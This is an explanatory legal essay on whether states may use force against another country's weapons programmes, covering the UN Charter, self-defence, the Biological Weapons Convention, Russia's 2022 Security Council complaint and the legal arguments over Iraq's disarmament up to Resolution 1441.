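# The Legality of Using Force Against Weapons Programmes, and Whether It Extends to AI Development

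## The ban on force between states and its exceptions

International law forbids states to use force against one another, with two settled exceptions: a state may defend itself against an armed attack, and it may use force when the UN Security Council authorises it. A state has a weaker legal case for destroying another country's biological, chemical or nuclear weapons programme, meaning the research, production and stockpiling that come before any use of the weapon. Governments have argued about such strikes for more than sixty years, and some writers now ask whether the same arguments could apply to force against the development of advanced AI.

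Suppose a government learns that a hostile neighbour is building a weapon that could kill millions of people, at a plant that needs another year before it can produce anything. The neighbour has made no threat and moved no troops. Bombers could destroy the plant tonight, but by next year the work may have moved underground. Can the government legally bomb the plant now?

Most international lawyers would say that a state may not use force against another state's weapons programme unless the Security Council has agreed. Their answer depends on a short treaty text, the unwritten law around it, and what counts as an attack.

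### The Charter's rule and the two ways around it

The ban is in Article 2(4) of the Charter of the United Nations, signed in 1945. Members must not threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in a way that conflicts with the organisation's purposes.

The argument that a single bombing raid leaves a state's "territorial integrity or political independence" intact, because it takes no land and topples no government, has had little success. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice (1986), the UN's principal court, considered American support for the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and direct American attacks on ports and oil installations. Although the United States had annexed no territory, the court held by twelve votes to three that the attacks broke the ban on force.

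Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can authorise force if it finds a threat to the peace and judges that sanctions would not be enough, even if no attack has occurred. Any of its five permanent members can block the decision. A state acting without the Council's authorisation has to rely on Article 51, which is narrower. It preserves each state's "inherent right" to defend itself, alone or together with other states, "if an armed attack occurs", but only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

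Lawyers have disputed for decades whether a state must wait to be attacked before using force in self-defence. *The Challenge to Jus ad Bellum* (Magi, 2022), a study of strikes on weapons programmes, separates two claims that politicians tend to treat as one. Anticipatory self-defence is force against an imminent attack. Preventive force is used against a risk that might later become an attack. *Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States* (Wilmshurst, 2005), a statement of the law prepared at the London institute Chatham House, describes the first as widely, though not universally, accepted and finds no legal basis for the second. On the facts given, bombing the unfinished plant would be preventive.

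Article 51 also requires a state that uses force in self-defence to report it to the Security Council immediately. In the Nicaragua case, the court treated this as a treaty obligation and not as a condition of self-defence under customary international law, so failing to report does not by itself defeat a claim of self-defence. The court added that a missing report may be a sign that the state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defence, though filing one proves only that the state has made the claim.

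### What counts as an armed attack

Article 2(4) refers to "force" and Article 51 to an "armed attack". The International Court of Justice read "armed attack" as the narrower term, covering only the gravest uses of force, as judged by their "scale and effects". An invasion by regular troops qualifies. So does sending armed bands across a border, if their actions would have been an armed attack had regular troops carried them out. A "mere frontier incident" does not qualify. Neither does supplying rebels with weapons or logistics, although such help may well be an unlawful use of force or intervention.

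A state can therefore suffer illegal force and still have no right to use force in self-defence. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Partial Award* (2005) illustrates the consequences. Eritrea said that Ethiopian militia had killed eight of its soldiers near the disputed town of Badme on 6 and 7 May 1998. On 12 May at least two Eritrean brigades, with tanks and artillery, attacked the town and other places along the border. Eritrea later pleaded self-defence. The commission, a tribunal that the two countries had set up by agreement, held that local clashes between small infantry units are not an armed attack, even when soldiers die in them. Eritrea therefore had no right of self-defence, and its offensive broke Article 2(4), so it owed compensation. The commission also remarked that Eritrea had never reported its action to the Security Council.

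Both rulings have been challenged. Gray (2006) argues in *The Eritrea/Ethiopia Claims Commission Oversteps Its Boundaries* that the tribunal should have declined to decide the point, because the two governments had never clearly agreed to let it judge the resort to war. Wilmshurst rejects the threshold itself. She argues that any use of armed force is an armed attack, and that an incident's small scale matters mainly as evidence that it was a mistake, or as a limit on how much force is needed in reply. Her concern is that a high threshold lets a hostile state inflict a series of small injuries, each too slight to justify a forcible response. The court's threshold is still the usual starting point, even for states and tribunals that want to change it.

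Lawyers' disagreement over small uses of force matters less for a weapons plant, because building a weapon is not a use of force at all. Bombing the plant is a use of force, and a raid large enough to destroy an industrial site could well have the scale and effects of an armed attack. The state that owns the plant would then have a right of self-defence.

Collective self-defence, in which one state fights on behalf of another, also requires an armed attack. The Nicaragua judgment adds two conditions. The state being defended must have declared itself the victim of an armed attack, and it must have asked for help. Its ally may not rely on its own assessment that the state is under attack. In April 2026 the legal adviser of the US State Department defended the American war on Iran partly as collective self-defence at Israel's request. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation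 Epic Fury and International Law”* replies that a request does not help when the memorandum fails to establish an armed attack by Iran for the two allies to repel.

### The unwritten law behind the treaty

The Nicaragua court reached all this without applying the Charter directly. The United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction except for disputes arising under multilateral treaties, so the judges turned to customary international law, the unwritten rules that form when states generally behave in a certain way because they regard it as law. They found that custom contains its own ban on force and its own right of self-defence, both close to the Charter's in substance. Custom also requires defensive force to be necessary and proportionate, limits that Article 51 does not spell out.

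The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018) sets out two elements that must each be proved separately to establish that a customary rule exists. The first is a general practice, which must be widespread, representative and consistent, but need not be old. The second is *opinio juris*, states' belief that they are exercising a legal right or obeying a legal duty, not merely following a habit. Both words and deeds count as practice. Silence can count as acceptance, but only if states were able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

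States break the ban on force fairly often, but the court thought the custom had survived. It required only that states' conduct generally fit the rule and that other states treat departures as breaches. It also considered how an offending state justifies its conduct. A government that uses force and claims self-defence is appealing to an exception within the rule, and so confirms the rule even if the claim is false.

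If the state that bombed the plant insists that an attack was about to begin, it is not challenging existing law, and the dispute is about facts. If it says that any state may destroy a dangerous weapon before its owner finishes building it, it is claiming a new right. One such claim does not change the law, but the court accepted that reliance on a new exception might tend to modify customary law if other states came to share it in principle. Lawyers therefore pay close attention to how other governments reacted to each past strike on a weapons programme, because their protests, excuses and silences are evidence of whether they accept such an exception.

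The ban on aggression is harder to change than ordinary customary law because it is generally held to be a peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*. The *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022) of the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on the development of international law, define such a norm as one that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no derogation, and that only a later norm of the same rank can modify. A very large and representative majority of states, though not all, must recognise that status.

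The evidence that the prohibition of aggression is peremptory consists largely of statements by states and legal bodies. As early as 1966, the commission called the Charter's law on force a "conspicuous example" of a peremptory rule. Both sides in the Nicaragua case invoked that idea in their pleadings, including the government accused of using force. The annex to the 2022 text lists norms that the commission had earlier described as peremptory, and the prohibition of aggression comes first, before the prohibitions of genocide and slavery.

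Self-defence is no counterexample. It marks where the prohibition stops, so a state defending itself is not asking for leave to depart from it.

The label has practical effects. A treaty that allowed its members to commit aggression against outsiders who build certain weapons would be void. A state that had always objected to the rule would still be bound by it. Under the commission's text, a state also cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm with the pleas that sometimes excuse lesser wrongs, including necessity, the claim that the act was the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril.

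The commission's list names "aggression", which may be narrower than the full range of force that Article 2(4) forbids, so a lawyer could argue that a minor incursion breaks only ordinary international law. That argument would be weak for the bombing of a weapons plant, because the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes the bombardment of another state's territory.

### Starting a war and fighting one

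The rules described so far govern whether a state may resort to force, and lawyers call them *jus ad bellum*. A separate body of rules, the law of armed conflict or *jus in bello*, governs how soldiers must behave once fighting starts. It protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded, and it restricts weapons and targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to have these rules respected, insists that neither body of law may influence how the other applies. Civilians and prisoners did not choose the war, and because warring states never agree on which of them is the aggressor, rules that protected only the side in the right would soon protect nobody. Both sides therefore have the same duties in battle.

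A state can therefore comply with the ban on force while violating the law of armed conflict, or the reverse. Ethiopia was attacked in May 1998 and was entitled to drive the invaders out, but in a separate award in 2003 the same claims commission held it liable for, among other things, failing to prevent the beating of Eritrean prisoners at capture. Now suppose the plant is a military site, and the pilots strike at night when it is nearly empty, use precise weapons and take every feasible precaution for the people who live nearby. They may break no rule of the law of armed conflict, but the government that sent them has still violated Article 2(4).

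Mixing up the two bodies of law can make an illegal war look legal. The American memorandum of April 2026 argued that the United States was already in an armed conflict with Iran and so did not have to keep reassessing whether its force was necessary and proportionate. Just Security objects that, for the purpose of protecting victims, very little is needed for an "armed conflict" to exist; the capture of one soldier may be enough. That threshold is low in order to protect prisoners, so meeting it cannot sensibly also give a state permission to use force.

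### Having a weapon and attacking with it

Treaties treat nuclear weapons differently from biological and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons in much the same way and also forbids their use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most of its parties to acquire nuclear weapons but tolerates the arsenals of five (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. A 2017 treaty prohibits nuclear weapons outright, but no state that has them is a party.

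A neighbour that builds such a weapon may thus be breaking a promise, or it may never have made one. In the Nicaragua case, the United States complained that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive and proved its aggressive intent. The government in the example would make a similar complaint about the plant. The International Court of Justice called the US allegation irrelevant. It said that international law has no rules limiting a state's level of armaments except those the state has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise".

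Even if a state has accepted such a limit, violating it is a breach of a disarmament obligation and not, by itself, an armed attack. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the court similarly declined to endorse the view that merely possessing them is an unlawful threat of force. Wilmshurst also holds that possession without hostile intent gives other states no right of self-defence. But she adds that a state judging whether an attack is imminent may take into account that intent is hard to read from outside and that a wrong guess about a weapon of this kind could be catastrophic. Much of the later argument depends on this qualification.

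## What the Biological Weapons Convention allows against a violator

Suppose now that the neighbour intends its unfinished plant to grow anthrax bacteria for bombs, and that both countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. The government that fears the plant can object that the neighbour is breaking a treaty as well as posing a danger. The Convention allows it to consult the neighbour, complain to the Security Council, ask for assistance if the Council finds it in danger, or leave the treaty, but no article allows it to use force.

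### A ban that depends on purpose

Under Article I, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. Article I also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

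The Convention bans germs according to their purpose rather than by a list, so it also covers organisms that nobody could have made in 1972. A laboratory may lawfully keep live anthrax to test a vaccine, but the same strain becomes illegal if its owner grows far more than vaccine work could explain, or grows it for a bomb. The Convention sets no numerical limits, so each government judges for itself what its peaceful work justifies, and no outside body routinely checks that judgment. The ban also leaves out research, because it starts at "development", and the text does not say when research becomes development.

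A photograph of fermentation tanks at a suspected weapons plant proves little, because vaccine makers use the same tanks. Bomb casings or sprayers built to spread bacteria would be much better evidence, because they have few innocent uses, but a weapons programme may not produce them until late. A state that claims self-defence has just as much difficulty proving what such a plant is for.

### From consultation to the Security Council

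Article V requires the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems that arise under the Convention. They can do this privately, and since 1991 any party has also been able to call a formal consultative meeting open to all the others. Cuba called the first one in 1997, alleging that an American aircraft had dropped a crop pest over its territory, but the meeting reached no definite conclusion.

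If consultation fails, Article VI allows a party that finds another in breach to complain to the Security Council, submitting "all possible evidence confirming its validity". Every party must cooperate with any investigation that the Council "may initiate", but the Council is free to do nothing. Any investigation must follow the UN Charter, so the Convention gives the Council no new powers. To order sanctions or authorise force, the Council would have to act under Chapter VII of the Charter, as it did after the 1991 Gulf War when it required Iraq to disarm and give up its biological programme.

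Under Article VII, parties undertake to assist any party that asks for help if the Security Council decides that a violation of the Convention has exposed that party to danger. Any permanent member can therefore prevent this duty from arising by vetoing the decision.

The Convention does not define "assistance" in Article VII, and the parties have discussed it mainly as medical supplies, protective equipment and expert help. A lawyer could argue that the word also covers military action, but that would not change whether a strike was legal. Article VII requires assistance to be "in accordance with the United Nations Charter", so military help would be lawful only in collective self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation.

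A party can withdraw from the Convention under Article XIII. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, and explain which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Withdrawal would end its promise under the Convention not to make biological weapons, but as a member of the United Nations it would still be bound by Article 2(4) of the Charter. Even if the Convention had included a right to strike violators, that right would have been subject to Article 103 of the Charter, under which members' Charter obligations prevail over their obligations under any other treaty.

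The gravest known violation never reached the Security Council. The Soviet Union, one of the Convention's three depositary governments, ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining, as President Yeltsin admitted in 1992. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The United States asked for an explanation the following year, and the Soviet Union blamed tainted meat. The United States did not lodge an Article VI complaint, which the Soviet Union could have vetoed, or claim that the breach entitled it to attack the plants. That restraint is weak evidence of what governments thought the Convention allowed, because nuclear deterrence explains it at least as well as law does.

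### The missing inspection system

In 1994 the parties set up a group to negotiate a protocol that would have added inspections. By 2001 it had a draft under which governments would declare their biodefence facilities every year, accept visits to randomly selected sites, and submit to an investigation by an independent body if another party accused them. The United States had taken part in the talks but rejected the draft that July, and negotiations on it stopped. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

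The parties are left with a yearly exchange of information, which many do not complete. Outside the Convention, the UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. This mechanism covers only use, so it cannot help a government that suspects its neighbour of producing a weapon.

A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of another party's site, and in cases of particular gravity the members' conference must bring the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and Article XII of the agency's Statute requires its board to report non-compliance to the same two bodies. The Council then starts from a technical organisation's findings, whereas a state complaining about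 biological weapons brings only its own evidence. But neither the chemical nor the nuclear agreement authorises anyone to use force, and the Council's powers are the same in all three cases.

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention reopened the question of inspections in December 2022, at the ninth of the conferences that review the treaty about every five years. They created a working group on seven subjects, one of them compliance and verification. Its mandate, reprinted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), covers "possible legally-binding measures". Under the mandate, the group must work by consensus and should preferably finish before the end of 2025.

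The group missed that date. By the end of its ninth session, in August 2026, delegations had agreed at least informally on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the observer Richard Guthrie. The parties are further from an inspection system than that figure suggests. Even the formally agreed paragraphs are provisional, and no state has to stand by them if the whole report fails. Much of the text concerns other matters, such as a body for scientific advice. The draft would leave verification to a new group, open to all parties, for further discussion.

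Delegations had to bargain even over what the new group may discuss. A machine transcript from the United Nations shows the Dutch facilitator presenting a compromise on 21 August that followed the structure of Article I. The group would discuss prohibited activities, agents and toxins and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. The meeting accepted this. Delegations found it harder to agree on whether the resulting arrangements could be legally binding. The United States had raised questions about that phrase earlier in the week, while India wanted any verification to apply equally to all parties. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions.

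Disputes over trade could also block the text on verification, because the whole report needs consensus. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes how some governments want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful work, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that might contribute to a weapon.

The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five working days to finish. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the Convention provided no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). If the delegates agree on a report, it will go to the 2027 review conference, which will decide what to do with it. Governments would then have to negotiate a verification system and bring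 it into force before inspectors could enter a suspect plant.

Iran brought a different proposal to the August session, a working paper on prohibiting attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities. The Convention has no article on such attacks, although Article 2(4) of the Charter already covers an attack by one state on another's laboratories.

### Russia's complaint of 2022

Russia is the only state that has ever used Article VI. In March 2022, soon after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it said it had found evidence of an American biological weapons programme there. It told the Security Council on 11 March that the US Defense Department was financing and supervising at least 30 laboratories in Ukraine, where scientists were making plague, anthrax and other diseases more dangerous. The United States denied this. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the same meeting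 that the UN knew of no such programme.

Russia then used the Convention's procedures in order. In June it sent written questions to the United States and Ukraine and asked for a formal consultative meeting under Article V. The United States replied in August that the questions consisted mostly of assertions, and of mischaracterisations of documents that Russia claimed to have obtained during the war. Eighty-nine parties attended the meeting in Geneva from 5 to 9 September. Ukraine and the United States answered the allegations, and the parties reached no consensus on the outcome.

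In Geneva, a large, mainly Western group of states rejected Russia's claims, and a small group backed Russia. A third group, almost as large as the first and including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, tried to mediate or avoided a verdict. The American ambassador therefore overstated the result in later telling the Security Council that an overwhelming number of those who spoke had found the claims unsubstantiated.

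On 24 October Russia lodged its complaint under Article VI, with a draft resolution to create a commission of all fifteen Council members. The commission would have had about four weeks to investigate, report and make recommendations. The draft did not specify who would chair the commission or how it would gather evidence. After a debate on 27 October and two rounds of talks among experts, the Council voted on 2 November. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and all ten elected members abstained.

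The draft failed because it received only two of the nine votes required. Even with nine, the three Western votes would have vetoed it. The speeches after the vote, in the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022), show why so many members withheld their support.

Several states thought Russia had no case. Ireland, Albania and Mexico said it had not produced credible evidence. Norway reviewed the documents attached to the complaint and found mainly Russia's own assertions and interpretations. It read the documents instead as evidence of the peaceful cooperation on disease that Article X encourages. The American ambassador added that Russia had itself taken part in such cooperation with the United States for nearly two decades.

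Members also objected to the commission. Mexico called the 28-day deadline unrealistic and said that no state could sit as judge in an inquiry meant to be independent. It contrasted the draft with the detailed mandate the Council gave its Iraq weapons inspectors in 1999. Norway disliked that the state making the complaint had also written the resolution.

The abstaining states took different positions. Norway abstained to protect Article VI from what it saw as a complaint made in bad faith. Mexico added that the Council should not refuse such a request merely because nobody had made one before. After the vote, India gave no view on the evidence, but said that parties should settle these matters through consultation and called for a binding verification protocol.

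Russia replied that Western governments had prejudged the evidence that the commission was supposed to examine. This is partly fair as a general complaint about Article VI. The text asks for "all possible evidence", which could mean whatever the complainant has. But Mexico treated credible evidence as a condition for opening an investigation, and Norway spoke of "probable cause". Under their reading, a state must come close to proving its case before anyone will investigate, and the Convention provides no inspectors to help it do so. Russia was in a better position than most complainants because it said it had obtained documents from Ukraine, but these still persuaded few governments.

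Russia's draft did not link the laboratories to the war, but Ireland accused Russia of misusing the Convention to justify its invasion. Russia raised the allegations again at the review conference that December, but the final document left them out.

The dispute revived in June 2026, when the US Director of National Intelligence released material on "longstanding" American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, according to RFE/RL's *US Releases Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*. A week later Russia's Defence Ministry said the documents supported its case, pointing to a map of Ukrainian laboratories that had studied the pathogens behind plague, anthrax and Ebola, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). Neither the funding nor the pathogens establish a breach. Public health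 laboratories study dangerous pathogens to detect and treat disease, and a breach of Article I requires a hostile purpose, or types and quantities of agents that peaceful work cannot explain.

### The duty to abstain

In November 2022 the United States and Russia both voted on whether the Security Council should investigate Russia's complaint against the United States. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter appears to forbid both votes. It provides that in decisions under Chapter VI, which deals with the peaceful settlement of disputes, "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting".

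There is a good argument that this rule covers complaints under the Convention. Article 34 of the Charter, which is in Chapter VI, lets the Council investigate any dispute to find out whether it endangers peace. If one state accuses another of making biological weapons and the other denies it, they have a dispute. A decision to send investigators will therefore normally fall under Chapter VI, and nothing in Russia's draft suggested otherwise. If the permanent members followed the rule, none of them could veto an inquiry into its own laboratories.

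In the UN's early years, Council members sometimes followed the abstention rule. Britain and France abstained in 1946 on proposals about removing their troops from Syria and Lebanon. Argentina abstained in 1960 on a resolution about Israel's abduction of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory. Since then the practice has nearly disappeared. Russia vetoed a draft resolution on Crimea in 2014 without objection on this ground. When it vetoed another on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, only Norway said, after the vote, that Russia should have abstained.

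The wording makes the duty easy to avoid. A member can call the matter a "situation" rather than a dispute, deny that it is a party, or say that the Council is acting under Chapter VII, where the duty does not apply. If another member objects, the Council itself must decide. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice held that the duty applies only once the Council has determined that a dispute exists and that certain members are parties to it. The permanent members also claim a veto over these preliminary decisions, known as the double veto, and the Council has never formally voted on one.

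Self-interest also discourages states from demanding that others abstain. An American demand that Russia abstain in 2022 would have carried no immediate risk, because the draft had no chance of passing. But Russia could have cited that demand against the United States the next time the Council discussed American conduct.

The rule probably still applies despite long disuse. Libya invoked it in 1992, Ukraine complained in 2016 that members were ignoring it, and Germany said in 2023 that Russia had violated it, so it is hard to argue that UN members as a whole have agreed to abandon it. The jurist Hans Kelsen argued in 1950 that a vote cast in breach of the rule is illegal and should not count. To act on that view, the Council would have to declare a resolution adopted despite a permanent member's "no", and the other four permanent members would have to accept that their own votes could be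 disregarded in the same way.

Russia's draft would have failed even if Russia and the United States had both abstained, as the rule requires. China would have been its only supporter, and Britain and France could still have vetoed it. The rule also covers only the fact-finding stage. If investigators found a weapons programme, sanctions or force would require a decision under Chapter VII, which an accused permanent member could veto.

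### Whether a breach of the treaty permits a strike

A government that fails to get action from the Security Council may argue instead that it is no longer bound by the treaty because its neighbour broke it. The law of treaties partly supports this argument. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers "material breach", which includes violating a provision essential to a treaty's purpose. Secretly stockpiling anthrax would clearly be a material breach.

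When one party to a multilateral treaty commits such a breach, the others may suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any other party may suspend it for itself if the breach radically changes everyone's position. Disarmament treaties are the standard example of this last case, because each party gives up a weapon on the understanding that the rest will do the same.

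These remedies affect only the treaty that the violator broke. The parties' duty not to bomb one another does not come from the Biological Weapons Convention, so suspending the Convention cannot remove it. At most, suspension would free the wronged state from its own promise not to make biological weapons, and even that is doubtful because the parties undertook in Article I "never in any circumstances" to make them. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that wants to suspend a treaty must also notify the other parties, normally wait three months, and seek a peaceful settlement if any of them objects.

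Countermeasures look more promising, because they allow a state to break a different obligation from the one the violator broke. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set out the conditions. The injured state must first call on the violator to comply, and must normally give notice and offer to negotiate. Its countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury, aim to bring the violator back into compliance, and stop once it complies. The government in the example might freeze its neighbour's assets or stop performing a trade agreement. But it could not justify bombing the plant as a countermeasure, because Article 50 excludes measures that affect "the obligation to refrain from the threat or use of force" in the UN Charter.

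The commission's articles are not a treaty, and lawyers have looked for exceptions to Article 50. Judge Bruno Simma argued in a separate opinion in the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003 that a state facing hostile force too minor to count as an armed attack may answer with limited force of its own. An arbitral tribunal took the stricter view in *Guyana v. Suriname* in 2007, holding that countermeasures may not involve force. Even if Simma is right, his argument would not help here, because it concerns a state already facing military action, and the neighbour in the example has so far only built a plant.

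Lack of evidence is the main obstacle to an Article VI complaint, but the International Court of Justice's 1949 judgment in *Corfu Channel* suggests that a state may not send soldiers into a suspected violator's territory even to collect samples. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors. The Royal Navy then swept the channel without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines as evidence. The Court held Albania responsible for the explosions, but it also ruled that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty and rejected the claim that a state may intervene by force to obtain proof.

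### States outside the Convention

The Convention has at least 185 parties, but some states have not joined. Israel never signed it, and Egypt signed without ratifying. A state that has only signed must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Otherwise, only other treaties or customary international law can bind non-parties, and the rules that apply depend on whether a state uses biological weapons or only possesses them.

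The ban on using biological weapons is firmly part of customary international law. States first wrote it into the Geneva Protocol of 1925, though many reserved a right to retaliate in kind. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary humanitarian law found that the ban binds every state, in civil wars as well as wars between countries.

Whether custom also forbids possession is less certain. Nearly every state has renounced biological weapons, and no government openly claims a right to have them, which is good evidence that a customary ban exists or is forming. But *opinio juris* is hard to prove. Parties to the Convention may be disarming only because they promised to, and so few states remain outside it that their conduct provides little evidence. On a cautious reading, custom clearly forbids a non-party to use biological weapons and probably forbids it to stockpile them.

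If the neighbour in the example had never joined the Convention, the government that fears its plant could not use Article VI, which covers only breaches by another party. It could still go to the Security Council, since Article 35 of the Charter allows any UN member to bring a dangerous dispute there. If customary law banned possession, the government could also accuse the neighbour of breaking the law and perhaps take countermeasures, but these could not involve force.

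## Force authorised by the UN Security Council

A government that fears its neighbour's anthrax plant could lawfully bomb it if the Security Council authorised the strike, even if the neighbour had attacked nobody and broken no treaty. The Council has never authorised a strike solely to stop a weapons programme. It came closest over Iraq, though governments still disagree about how close it came.

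### From a threat to the peace to the use of force

Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter requires the Council first to determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It can then order measures short of force, such as trade embargoes or cutting transport links (Article 41). If it considers that these "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate", it can take military action, including blockades (Article 42). Because of the words "would be", the Council can skip sanctions that it expects to fail.

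UN members must carry out the Council's decisions. The neighbour also cannot object that its laboratories are a domestic matter, because Article 2(7), which bars the UN from intervening in states' internal affairs, makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII.

The Charter does not define "threat to the peace". In January 1992 the Council's members, meeting for the first time at the level of heads of state and government, declared that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was one. The Council could therefore treat an unfinished anthrax plant as a threat to the peace if enough members agreed, and the difficulty would be getting the votes. A decision needs nine votes and no veto. By long practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision, as China did in November 1990 when the Council authorised the war to free Kuwait.

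The Charter's drafters expected the Council to command troops that members would provide through agreements under Article 43, but no state ever made such an agreement. The Council instead authorises willing states to use force, usually with the phrase "all necessary means" or "all necessary measures". Lawyers look for those words when a government claims the Council's permission.

### Disarming Iraq

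Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. On 29 November, the Council adopted Resolution 678, which authorised states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" to uphold the Council's demand that Iraq withdraw and to restore peace and security in the area. A coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out by the end of February 1991.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to accept the destruction, under international supervision, of its chemical and biological weapons and the facilities for researching and making them. It also had to give up any nuclear weapons work and all ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. These terms went beyond Iraq's existing treaty obligations, since no general treaty banned such missiles and Iraq had signed the Biological Weapons Convention without ratifying it. The Council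 set up a special commission of inspectors, UNSCOM, and made the IAEA responsible for the nuclear part of the task. United Nations (2006) describes this as the first international inspection regime with authority to destroy a country's banned programmes.

Iraq denied that it had ever had a biological weapons programme. UNSCOM's early visits included Al Hakam, a remote plant south-west of Baghdad that Iraq had declared as a producer of single-cell protein for animal feed. The inspectors noticed that some of the sites had equipment with both civilian and military uses, but they found no conclusive evidence of weapons work (United Nations, 2003). In 1994 an internal inspection report concluded that Al Hakam could not be used to make biological weapons, which infuriated some of the inspectors on the team (CBW Events).

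UNSCOM uncovered the programme largely by tracking supplies. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996) describes how UNSCOM staff tried in autumn 1994 to trace all the equipment and growth media (nutrients for culturing bacteria) that Iraq had acquired. Iraq could not account for tonnes of the media. After interviewing more than fifty Iraqis, UNSCOM concluded that Al Hakam was a dedicated weapons plant, and it confronted the government in February 1995. Iraq admitted to an offensive programme on 1 July but still denied having put any agent into weapons. It admitted in August that it had done so, after Hussein Kamel, the general who had run its military industries, fled the country. According to Iraq, Al Hakam had made more than 8,000 litres of anthrax in 1990.

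In May and June 1996, Iraqi workers demolished every building at Al Hakam with explosives, supervised by twenty UNSCOM staff from seven countries. They set several hundred pieces of equipment in concrete but left the roads intact so inspectors could return and check that nobody was rebuilding. United Nations (1996) reports that nobody was hurt.

The coalition left Al Hakam unbombed in 1991 because its planners did not know what it was. Inspectors with a right of entry took four years to find out. Iraq had accepted them only after losing a war and while under severe sanctions, and it still often obstructed them. It blocked a team at several sites in June 1996 and stopped cooperating altogether in 1998. That December the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, in Operation Desert Fox, without a new Security Council resolution.

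### Whether the authority of 1990 had revived

In Resolution 1441, adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002, the Council found Iraq in "material breach" of Resolution 687. It gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply, sent in a new inspection body called UNMOVIC, and recalled its warnings of "serious consequences". When the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, they argued that Resolutions 678, 687 and 1441 together authorised the invasion. The United States, unlike Britain, also relied on its 2002 National Security Strategy, which set out a doctrine of acting early against distant threats.

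The best account of the British case is the secret advice that Lord Goldsmith, the attorney general, gave Prime Minister Tony Blair on 7 March 2003. In that advice, *Full text* (Goldsmith, 2005), he said that international law did not recognise the American doctrine, then examined what he called the revival argument.

The argument begins with the claim that Resolution 678 never expired. Its second purpose, restoring peace and security in the area, was broader than freeing Kuwait, so on this reading the ceasefire only suspended the authority to use force, and no later resolution ended it. Peters (2004), in *International Law and the Use of Force*, answers that the Council authorised force only in response to Iraq's occupation of Kuwait. She notes that the phrase "all necessary means" appears in neither Resolution 687 nor Resolution 1441, and that in 687 the Council reserved any "further steps"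 for itself. The closest wording in 687 is a promise of "all necessary measures" to protect Kuwait's border, which also refers to action by the Council itself.

Peters argues, less persuasively, that the ceasefire was between Iraq and the UN, so individual states could not respond to a breach. Paragraph 33 of Resolution 687 declares a ceasefire between Iraq, Kuwait and the states cooperating with Kuwait. The coalition could fairly claim to be a party to the ceasefire, although the Council had set the terms.

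Supporters also had to show that a serious breach of those terms revived the authority to use force. They had some precedent. The Council's president issued statements condemning Iraqi breaches shortly before coalition air raids in January 1993, and Britain gave revival as its legal basis for both those raids and Desert Fox. The UN's chief lawyer, Carl-August Fleischhauer, had accepted the idea in 1992. But both he and the British government held that only the Council could decide whether a breach had occurred. The United States treated a breach as an objective fact, which any member state could assess. Goldsmith knew of no other country that agreed. On the American view, a coalition member could have restarted the war whenever it judged Iraq to be in breach.

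In Resolution 1441, the Security Council found Iraq in material breach of its obligations (paragraph 1) and decided that any further failure to cooperate would be another material breach (paragraph 4). Supporters of the 2003 invasion argued that, because the Council had made this finding in advance, it did not need to make another one later. Paragraph 12 required the Council to meet if inspectors reported a violation, but only to "consider" the situation. France and Russia had proposed wording that would have required a further decision, but the United States refused it.

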